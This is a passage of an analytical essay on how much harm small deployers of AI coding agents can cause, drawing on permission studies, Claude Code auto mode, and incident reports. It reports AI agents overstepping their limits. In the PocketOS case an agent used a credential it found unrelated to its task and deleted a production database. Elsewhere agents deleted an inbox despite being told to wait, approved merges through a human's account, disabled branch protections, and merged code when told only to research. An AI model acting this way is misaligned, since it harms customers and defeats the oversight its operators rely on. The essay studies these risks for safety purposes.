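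Records of people's settings don't depend on their memories. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the source of the plot of risk against autonomy described earlier, also reports how Claude Code users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it.) Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Watching can work well if the agent is slowly rewriting a program in the wrong way, but nobody can interrupt the agent in time if it deletes a database in one second.

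It isn't clear that experience itself makes people more permissive. People who dislike approving actions might keep using Claude Code for longer, while more cautious people give up. Claude Code also defaulted to manual approval during the study, so some people may have needed time to find the setting they already wanted. Even if experience does matter, it doesn't show how much someone has at stake, since a person with 750 sessions might be a hobbyist with nothing valuable or an engineer at a bank.

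Anthropic's own staff also became less involved. Between August and December 2025, they went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These employees probably have access to far more valuable systems than most hobbyists do. Giving the agent more freedom may have been reasonable if it was making fewer mistakes, but it means that people with a lot at stake don't necessarily supervise agents closely.

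For customers using Anthropic's public API, the study found some human involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Complex tasks aren't always dangerous, but Anthropic's examples include autonomously finding unknown security flaws. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human who wasn't there. The same problem affects the overall figure of 73%, and probably the 80% of actions that seemed to have at least one safeguard.

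The plot seems to support the idea that people give agents less freedom when more is at stake, but the riskiest cluster Anthropic listed doesn't fit. The high-risk, high-autonomy corner is nearly empty, and some individual clusters also match the idea, such as retrieving patients' medical records, which scored 4.4 for risk and only 3.2 for autonomy. The riskiest cluster, which involved hiding code that steals API keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy.

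If those thefts were security tests, a high autonomy score might not be worrying, since a company could be letting an agent attack a fake system. Claude could use only the context it saw, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. The researchers treat the scores as useful for comparing actions, not for measuring how much damage an action could do.

The study also can't show whether people who turned on auto-approve were doing riskier or safer things than other users. Its data on auto-approve come from Claude Code, while its risk scores come from the public API, where Anthropic can't reliably link separate actions into sessions.

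### Permissions in public files

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub. These files list which commands the agent may run without asking, which it must ask about and which it may never run. Of these files, 22.2% let the agent delete files and directories without asking, and only 1.1% had any rule forbidding an action.

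Some permissions that sound harmless were just as broad. 29.0% of the files allowed a command called "find", which searches for files but can also run any other program. 14.5% allowed the agent to run any Python program, which could do almost anything the user could. A developer who agreed to these permissions but not to deletion might wrongly think the agent couldn't delete anything.

Developers don't usually publish these files, because they are meant for one person's computer. Those who do may be less experienced or less careful than others, which would make UpGuard's figures too high. Companies with private repositories are missing. UpGuard also treats each file as a user, although one person could have published several. The files don't show whether the agent was in a sandbox, or whether the developer's employer had forbidden certain actions through a central setting. UpGuard sells security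 products, so it has some reason to find danger, but anyone could check its figures by counting the same files.

In UpGuard's study, 19.7% of the files allowed the agent to upload changes to GitHub without asking. UpGuard warns that this can give the agent access to all of the developer's repositories, even if the file belongs to a personal project. A developer who allows this because the project is only a weekend game could therefore also let the agent change their employer's code. A survey about "personal projects" would miss this danger, because little is at stake in the game itself.

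In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) found a similar lack of limits in 10,008 public repositories. Fewer than 1% of agent configuration files set any permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the files that automate tasks such as building and testing software. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because the program that looked for permissions was unreliable and had only 31 true positives. If the difference is real, it might reflect the conventions of each tool more than how much developers care about risk.

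### Defaults have changed since these files appeared

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command unless the user changed its settings. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a classifier model, rather than a person, checks each action, allowing those it judges safe and blocking those it judges risky. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

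On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another setting could keep it. Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, although Anthropic planned to change their default later. In an October 22 update, Anthropic still promised to email Enterprise administrators before making that change.

So from August, a hobbyist on a Pro plan and a bank on an Enterprise plan could have had different settings without either having chosen them. If a survey found that hobbyists approved fewer actions by hand, the reason might be Anthropic's schedule more than the hobbyists' own preferences. Wu and colleagues' survey has this problem because it ran in August and September, asked about the past month, and 79.2% of its respondents often used Claude Code. Some people on cheaper plans would have stopped seeing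 most approval requests, while many at large companies would still have been getting them.

Auto mode also makes it harder to decide who counts as permissive, because it is a form of auto-approve but its classifier restricts and monitors the agent. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. If the rate is similar in real work, small customers who kept the new default may have been safer than large ones who kept approving actions by hand.

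Auto mode would have allowed the remaining 11%, or 116 dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

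Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. These users are much closer to what this argument calls permissive, but the figures don't separate individuals from large companies. Large companies clearly have some of these users. The payroll company Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tiring of approval requests and starting to bypass the checks entirely.

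Companies can respond by choosing a default for everyone or turning auto mode off. This could make employees more careful than their own stake would, as long as the company knows which settings are safe. But one administrator's mistake can then affect hundreds of people. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies records both what a deployer allows an agent to do and how much damage the agent could cause with its access. Each has part of the information:

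| Study | What it records about permissions | What it records about possible harm | What the deployer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Developers' own accounts | The kinds of system they work on | Not measured |
| Salerno and colleagues | Practitioners' own accounts | Which requests they consider risky | Not measured |
| Anthropic's autonomy study | Use of auto-approve in Claude Code | A model's risk scores for other customers' actions | Not measured |
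| UpGuard | Rules in public settings files | Commands the agent may run | Not measured |

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has some of the missing details for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic used a model to infer users' occupations from their sessions and estimate what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. It used this information to study who succeeds with the agent, not who turns on auto-approve. Combining it with the data on auto-approve would help, but a task's price is a poor guide to how much harm it could do, since a freelancer might charge $50 to fix a script with access to a million customer records.

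A better dataset would have a row for each deployed agent. It would record the agent's settings, whether the deployer chose them, and how often a person actually checks the agent's actions. It would list every account and credential the agent could use, including any it could find on the same computer, and estimate the most harm it could do with each. It would also include the deployer's assets and the size of their organisation. Without the assets, a researcher couldn't tell whether people were careful because they had a lot to lose or because their agents could hurt others.

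No single company is likely to have all of this information. Anthropic can see whether someone uses auto-approve, but it may not know what the agent's passwords give access to. The customer's cloud provider might know that, but not how carefully anyone watches the agent. Companies could combine both kinds of information for their own staff, while independent researchers would have to inspect volunteers' computers. The volunteers would probably be more careful than average, and some would clean up their stored passwords before the inspection.

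The dataset would also have to be large. In the invented example from the first section, only 99 of 100,000 deployers were both permissive and able to cause $10 million of harm. A random sample of 203 deployers would contain an average of 0.2 such deployers, so it would usually contain none. The true share could then still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 times the share in the example, using the standard 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the sample size. To find about 30 such deployers, researchers would need to sample around 30,000, or deliberately look for people with dangerous access and adjust for this afterwards.

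An experiment could resolve some of the remaining doubt about what people really do. While participants worked on their own projects, researchers could occasionally replace a permission request with one for a dangerous command that could never run, as in the test with 1,053 people. With the consent of participants' employers, they could compare how often people noticed the danger when the command seemed to threaten a hobby project, their employer's code or a customer's data.

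## What hobbyists and small companies can damage

Some of the best-known accidents with AI agents hurt only the person running the agent. In September 2026, a developer said on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent to repair software that analysed old stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project in which 614 folders were links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the links and deleted the live files too.

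The agent also destroyed the stored contents of the project's local version history, so the developer couldn't use it to restore the files. Claude Code has an undo feature, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* points out that it doesn't cover files the agent deletes with shell commands. The story rests on the developer's own post, which is no longer online, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says only that the deletion "allegedly" happened. If it did, it fits the reassurance well, because the project that the developer gave the agent enough freedom to wipe out was their own. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar case, in which another developer lost their own files.

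TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, lost hundreds of emails from her main inbox in early 2026. Her OpenClaw agent deleted them although she had told it to wait for her confirmation. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her Mac mini.

Yue's loss was fairly small, but her agent probably had broad access. Software that can delete email can often send it too, and whoever controls an inbox can usually reset the passwords of other accounts. Only Yue was harmed because of what the agent happened to do, which is weak evidence of what it could have done. She also hadn't meant to be permissive, but she gave the agent an instruction when she needed a restriction that it couldn't override.

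### Other people's property

The second premise of the reassurance is that deployers with little to lose have little access. This is often true of people whose agents can affect only what they own. It is much less true of a company with custody, which holds or controls something on behalf of someone else. Such a company's access depends on what its customers entrust to it, regardless of its own wealth.

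A three-person software company can often store another thousand customers' records for a few dollars, whereas a warehouse needs a bigger building to store more of other people's furniture. The software company also needs the power to change the records it stores, for example to update a booking.

Suppose a company with $100,000 of assets has 200 customers, and losing their records would cost each of them $5,000. An agent with access to all the records could do $1 million of harm, ten times what the company could pay, so the company would be judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. If it signed up another 200 customers and spent all the extra revenue on salaries, the potential harm would double to $2 million while its assets stayed the same.

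Customers can refuse to give their records to a company that seems careless. A bank might send a long security questionnaire before signing a contract, but a small business may not know what to ask.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for rental companies, mainly car rental companies, to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. Both PocketOS and its customers are small businesses. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers were using. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS founder Jer Crane.

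The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. When a credential there didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed a credential to do this, and it found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but anyone holding it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production data, and the backups PocketOS was relying on disappeared with it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

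When Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the real cause, though this one fits the other facts.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some recent customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

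More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored everything within an hour from internal emergency backups, according to the Greek daily Τα Νέα's *Αδιανόητο* (2026).

Railway also changed the API behavior that had made the deletion immediate. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs and agents use, took effect at once. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that API deletions would have the same 48-hour undo period.

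PocketOS is a strong counterexample to the second premise, but a less clear example of a permissive deployer. Crane had plenty to lose, since the agent could have ended his business. He had also written safety rules for the project, although nothing forced the agent to follow them or to get anyone's approval before it ran the command. He thought the token could only be used to manage domains. If a survey had asked him the day before how much damage the agent could do, he would probably have described a test environment and been put in the low-reach group.

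### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway gave its side in a post on its blog, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on the token, the backups and who was at fault.

Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives its holder full control. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab partly blames a token-creation flow that didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong that no narrower token existed, but the ones Abdelwahab lists restrict where someone can act more than what they can do there. A token for the production project might still have let the agent delete the production volume,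 even if PocketOS only wanted it for domains.

Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that these weren't real backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer, and that the agent's command only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Abdelwahab's claim that another copy existed, but it doesn't show that Crane could have known about it, and Railway didn't give Crane a clear answer for two days.

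Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway mostly blames the agent for bypassing protections Railway had built elsewhere, although Tom's Hardware read Railway's blog post as admitting some fault. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that some people on social media blamed Crane instead. PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it, and Railway could have prevented it by offering the 48-hour undo a week earlier. The rental companies couldn't have prevented it, because they didn't know an agent was involved.

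### Approvals at Bashi AI

PocketOS lost data because an agent used a credential that nobody had meant to give it. Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, gave its agents a powerful account on purpose. Manji (2026), who is one of the three and the technical lead, studied the company in *Who Approved This?*. The company's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts memos for credit funds, whose analysts make the lending decisions. A leak or a wrong figure could therefore hurt borrowers and funds that have no say in how the company uses agents.

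Bashi AI makes its releases from a shared version of its code called the main branch. Before merging a change into it, the company required the change to pass an automated test and get an approval from an account other than the one that proposed it. The approval is meant to show that a second person looked at the change. But Manji's agents acted through his GitHub account, and one of them reviewed colleagues' changes and submitted approvals, which GitHub recorded as Manji's.

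Between October 3 and 16, 2026, the main branch received 263 merges, not counting routine bot updates. All 263 satisfied the rule, but 71 of them (27%) did so only because an agent had submitted an approval through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

Manji decided on some of those 71 changes himself and had an agent pass on his decisions, and he left others to the agents. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can tell how many a person considered. An engineer's account approved the other 192 merges, but one of the two engineers said they have agents draft their reviews and don't read every line themselves. This engineer does check the agents' findings before posting anything.

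Agents could also switch the rule off. On September 25, before the company had begun working under the rule, one agent session stopped it from applying to administrators. Agents merged nine changes before restoring the rule for administrators about two hours later. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and put the requirement back ten seconds later. Written instructions were no more reliable than at PocketOS. In August, an agent that Manji's team had told only to research and report merged two changes.

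Manji documents a weakened control but reports no resulting loss, though one of his examples shows how a loss could happen. On October 16, an engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded both as ordinary ones, and the changes went in without the fix. In credit analysis, a wrong figure that looks right could affect someone's loan.

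Bashi AI is more careful than people imagine hobbyists to be. Prospective clients had asked how it protects their documents, and it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside check of a company's security controls. Before September 28, only 103 of 391 merges (26%) had both a passing test and a valid approval. From October 3, every merge into the main branch did. So pressure from customers can make a small company with custody more careful, which is consistent with the reassurance. But the customers would have seen the 100% and not the 71 approvals from agents. Manji plans to tell the auditor about these approvals, and to give agents their own accounts so that their approvals no longer count.

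The study covers one startup, where the rule stayed on for only two weeks. Manji chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers he surveyed, and had transcripts only from agents on his own machine. The study can't show how common this problem is at other startups, but any team whose agents share a person's account could have it without noticing.

### Hosts and publishers

PocketOS was a customer of Railway, a hosting company. Hosts like Railway store the passwords and keys that their customers' software needs, so a failure at one host can spread to thousands of companies. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway and decrypted some of the stored passwords and keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at no more than about 100,000, or 1.85% of the total. The thieves used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI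 charges, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*.

This was an outside attack, not an accident with an agent, so it shows only how much a host's systems can expose. But an agent can also search for a host's secrets. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reports that a Railway engineer admitted testing agents on Primcloud, a competitor. Primcloud's founder says the agents scanned its network and sought its customers' secrets. No data was lost. If the founder is right, one engineer's agents tried to get information that Primcloud's customers had never entrusted to him or to Railway.

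A software publisher can affect many people without holding any of their data, because they run its code on their own computers. Becoming a publisher can be easy. At the beginning of 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill for OpenClaw on ClawHub, its online marketplace, and nobody reviewed the code. In February, researchers at Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there, about 12% of the total, TechTarget reports. Some stole saved passwords and the contents of crypto wallets. OpenClaw has since started scanning skills for malware.

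The case shows that a publisher needed almost no money or reputation to get code onto strangers' computers, though the number of skills doesn't tell us how many computers they reached. The people behind those skills meant to do harm, so they aren't examples of permissive deployers, but an honest hobbyist with a popular skill would have had the same access. If that hobbyist let an agent publish updates without review, the agent's mistakes could reach everyone who installed them.

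### What a collection of incidents can show

A few cases can't establish how often small deployers hurt other people. The largest collection that might help is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to filter and group the reports and checked the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases. In 188 of these, an agent caused harm with no outside attacker involved.

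The published results don't break down the 188 cases by the size of the deployer or by who bore the loss, the two facts needed here. They do sort incidents by type:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls or bypassed restrictions | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| False or corrupted results that looked normal | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
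| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

These numbers add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, while ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that Railway recovered it. Cyera sells data-security products, so it benefits if companies find the total alarming. I would trust the collection for little more than evidence that these types of accident happen.

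The individual examples are somewhat reassuring. One user left Claude Code unattended for 40 minutes and said it deleted much of their hard drive. Three agents got stuck in loops and ran up bills of $47,000 each, and a trading agent lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. Most of these losses probably fell on the deployers themselves, if they were using their own money. Where customers clearly suffered, only one of the three deployers, PocketOS, was a small company. The other two were Amazon and the home-repair company Sears Home Services, whose AI chatbot exposed 3.7 million customer records.

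But Halamish and Tokarev chose these examples to illustrate their categories, so the mix doesn't show what is typical. Public reports are also biased. Someone who loses their own files may post about it on Reddit to warn others or get help. A startup that exposes its customers' records has good reasons to keep quiet, and may never find out. Halamish and Tokarev think that data exposure and weak access controls are badly underreported for similar reasons. If so, public collections overstate how often small deployers hurt themselves and understate how often they hurt other people.

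### Is most of the harm small and reversible?

Even when small deployers do hurt other people, I think the harm in most accidents is probably small and reversible. PocketOS got its data back, and Bashi AI reported no loss. Agents make far more mistakes in test folders than in production databases, and people can easily reverse many of those mistakes with version control and backups.

But even if most accidents are small, a few large ones can do most of the damage. In the invented example from the first section, 30 large failures did about ten times as much damage as 29,700 small ones.

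Whether someone can undo a deletion also depends on things the deployer may not know about. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, 2026, eleven days before the accident at PocketOS. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, although Railway says it keeps disaster backups for every customer. It isn't clear whether an agent was responsible or whether the customer got the data back. Cooper restored Crane's data after Crane's post had spread widely, and other customers may not have got the same help.

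The 48-hour undo is an improvement because it protects every Railway customer, including those who have never heard of PocketOS. It also shows that a host can sharply reduce an agent's reach without making its customers any more careful. But it helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days. A car rental company that opens on Saturday and finds no bookings will notice easily, but a wrong figure in a credit memo is much harder to spot and might not be discovered until a loan goes bad.

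Even a full recovery of the data doesn't undo all the harm. The rental companies got their records back on Sunday, but they had already spent Saturday doing emergency work by hand. Neither Crane nor Railway put a figure on the cost, which may have been modest for each rental company.

Leaks are worse, because a small company that restores its databases from a backup still can't remove the copies other people have made of its customers' confidential documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which organisations listed the consequences of incidents involving agents. Data exposure was the most common at 61%, compared with 35% for financial loss. The reported results aren't split by company size, and an exposure might mean only that one employee saw another's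 file.

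## API keys, rented computing and restricted models

Small deployers rarely own the computers that run their agents' models. They pay a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to run the models, and their software attaches an API key, a long string of random characters, to every request. The provider's server uses the key to look up the account, checks that the account may use the service and hasn't reached a limit, runs the model and adds the cost to the bill.

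The server can't identify who is using the key. A thief who copies it, or an agent that finds it in a file, can keep using it until someone cancels it. One agent found and used PocketOS's Railway token this way. How much they can spend depends on the account's limits, not on what the owner can afford. A provider that bills afterwards is in effect lending to its customers, so a student with $200 in the bank could owe $2,000 by morning.

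Google sets the limits for its Gemini models mostly by how much a customer has already paid:

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Cap on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links an active billing account | $250 |
| 2 | Has paid $100, and three days have passed since the first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | Has paid $1,000, and 30 days have passed since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

Someone who has paid Google $1,000 in total can therefore qualify for a cap 20 to 100 times that amount. A record of paying small bills is some evidence that a customer is honest, but it doesn't show that they could pay a $20,000 bill.

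### A bill for $82,314

In February 2026, a software company in Mexico with three developers ran up a Gemini bill of $82,314.44 in 48 hours. It normally spent about $180 a month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, one of the developers wrote on Reddit that a thief had used the company's API key to generate images and text, and that the bill would bankrupt the company if Google insisted on payment. The company's daily spending rose from about $6 to about $41,000, nearly 7,000 times as much. The developer's figure of a 455-fold spike compares two days' spending with a whole month's.

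A Google representative first replied that customers share responsibility for security, which in practice meant that the customer should have protected its key. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that Google had not offered to reduce the bill at that point. The story comes from the developer's own posts, and people disagreed about how the thief got the key.

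The developer blamed a thief, but the key would have worked equally well for an agent stuck in a loop, like the three in Cyera's collection that each ran up $47,000 in bills. A permissive deployer's agent could also expose the key to thieves by uploading it to a public website with some code.

The bill goes to the owner of the key, who may have a larger stake than they realised but can lose only what they have. If the company had $20,000 and went bankrupt, Google would be left with about $62,000 of unpaid charges. Google would lose less than that, because the price of a request is presumably higher than the cost of running it. Sometimes another business has to pay. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer says that Google collected the money from the reseller that had sold them the service.

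### Why budgets didn't stop the charges

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of A$10 on his Google Cloud account and woke up to a bill of A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400). The budget only triggered an alert. By the time he saw it, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card, and another A$15,000 went through while he was talking to customer support.

Davies had taken more care than most people would. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that he used two-factor authentication, audit logs and a separate key for each project. Months earlier, he had published a small web service from Google's AI Studio. Anyone who found its address could send it requests, and Google's software added his key to them, so the attacker could use the key without ever seeing it. Davies later found nine safety features that could have helped,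 all off by default.

His account also had a cap of $2,000, which should have stopped most of the charges. But when the attacker's spending helped push the bill past $1,000, Google automatically moved Davies to the next tier and raised the cap to at least $20,000. Google appears to have waived the charge after several days.

In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026), other customers said they had lost thousands of dollars within minutes despite setting limits. Google reimbursed the two who had spoken on the record, but said it would keep expanding spending limits automatically. Customers without a journalist's help might be less likely to get a refund. In another forum thread, *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a customer disputing a $6,909 bill quotes Google's support staff as saying that unintended use generally counts as "valid usage"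 unless Google made an error.

PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports that Google first let developers set a monthly dollar limit on each Gemini project on March 16, 2026, about a month after the Mexican company's bill. These caps take about ten minutes to work, and Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that customers must pay for anything spent during the delay.

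Ten minutes at the Mexican company's average rate would have cost about $290, so a cap would have prevented nearly all of its loss. But Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. At that rate, ten minutes would cost around $21,000.

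Prepayment is a stronger limit. New Gemini customers must buy at least $10 of credit before they can use the paid service, according to a June 2026 copy of Google's billing page on Tech Dev Notes (2026). A thief who steals the key of a hobbyist with $10 of credit can spend only that $10, so the reassurance is true for this kind of loss even if nobody is careful. But customers can set their credit to reload automatically, as Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* explains, and those who reach Tier 3 may be able to pay after use instead.

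Google Cloud's *Introducing Spend Caps* announces a broader version that can also pause traffic to other services, including Google Maps, once a project reaches its budget. Only selected customers could use it at the time.

### Old keys that gained new access

Some of these customers had never meant to create a key for an AI model. Google used the same kind of key for many services, and developers routinely put Google Maps keys in the public code of their web pages, mostly to identify the project. If someone later turned on Gemini in the same project, the old Maps key could also be used to make Gemini requests billed to that project, unless its owner had restricted the key.

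The security company Truffle Security found 2,863 public Google keys that worked for Gemini, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. In the forum thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a user says an old Maps key left their family's tyre shop in Brazil with a $14,000 bill it couldn't afford. The user says the theft happened nine days before Google's June 19 deadline for restricting such keys. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* describes another case, in which the poster had left a browser key unrestricted. A Google employee replied that the company can often detect keys on the public web and shut them down, as it had done within minutes to a key of his own.

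The tyre shop casts doubt on the second premise of the reassurance, that deployers with little to lose have little reach. The shop had little money and no interest in AI agents, yet its key gained thousands of dollars' worth of access without anyone there realising. If asked how much damage the key could do, the owners would have been wrong. A deployer who asks an agent to tidy up an old project may be just as wrong about the keys inside it.

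### How many keys leak

The most widely reported count comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys. It scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub for secrets written directly into the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets added in public commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

Public commits grew by 43% in the same period, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The increase in secrets therefore doesn't show that developers became more careless. However, SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that commits written with AI assistants were about twice as likely to contain a secret. Beginners may leak more secrets and also use AI more, so the comparison can't show that the assistants caused the leaks.

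About 1.28 million of the secrets belonged to AI services, 81% more than the year before, according to a summary of GitGuardian's findings in Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. A thief could use these keys to run up a bill like the Mexican company's. But a key on GitHub may already be cancelled or belong to an account with $10 of credit. GitGuardian's count doesn't show how much anyone could have spent with the keys, or how many thieves found them.

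Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves found exposed credentials and began reselling access within minutes. The victims incurred nearly $1 million in charges before stopping them. Help Net Security reports that another group tested keys from GitHub with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts.

Private code contains secrets too. According to Briefly's summary, 32.2% of internal repositories had at least one hardcoded secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Strangers normally can't read internal repositories, but an agent working in one can. This matters at least as much for large companies as for hobbyists, because the secrets in a large company's code may give access to more valuable accounts.

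Moltbook exposed 1.5 million API keys, more than all the leaked AI keys that GitGuardian counted in 2025. They are harder to compare with the figures above because, according to Wiz, the security company that found the open database, they were keys to the agents' accounts on Moltbook itself. Someone with one of these keys could post as the agent but couldn't charge model use to its owner. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents. A smaller but more dangerous leak came from private messages between agents, some of which contained keys for outside services such as OpenAI.

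Even so, Moltbook's creator could put 17,000 people at risk without needing their money or passwords, because they and their agents had given his site the data.

### OpenClaw installations on the open internet

OpenClaw's gateway is the program that receives messages and passes them to the agent. If the owner exposes it to the internet without a password, a stranger may be able to instruct the agent and use whatever keys the agent holds.

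The internet-scanning company Censys counted about 21,000 exposed installations at the end of January 2026, while the security company SecurityScorecard reported more than 135,000 in February. Adoption was growing quickly, but counting methods also affect the totals. In an earlier count, SecurityScorecard found about 40,000 installations at about 29,000 internet addresses, so the total depends on whether a company reports installations or addresses. Scans can also include password-protected gateways, so neither company's total is a count of agents that strangers could control.

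An installation can also be vulnerable without appearing in a scan. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent platforms, describes a serious OpenClaw flaw called ClawJacked. The flaw allowed cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a malicious web page uses a visitor's browser to connect to a program on the visitor's own computer. The study also reports that the number of known malicious OpenClaw skills eventually rose to 1,184, from the 341 that Koi Security first found.

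*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines the security concerns of OpenClaw's users and developers. It draws on 162 Reddit posts about concrete security problems, selected from more than 25,000, and 180 security issues from the project's GitHub page. One post described an installation with an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, plain-text passwords and poor logging, which would make its owner a permissive deployer by almost any standard.

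Akhond and colleagues also reconstructed how a key can leak without an attack on the gateway. A user asks OpenClaw to debug a project. The agent reads a configuration file that contains a key and includes the key in its reply. If that reply goes to a group chat, everyone in the chat can copy the key. The study can't show how often such leaks happen, because people on Reddit don't report every problem and some reports may be wrong. Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether attackers could exploit the leaks.

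### Do small deployers' keys matter less?

Thieves seem to prefer the accounts of large companies. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group says that people on criminal forums pay for company AI accounts but nobody pays much for a private person's, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). This is fairly good evidence for the reassurance, since thieves have a financial reason to know which accounts give them the most access.

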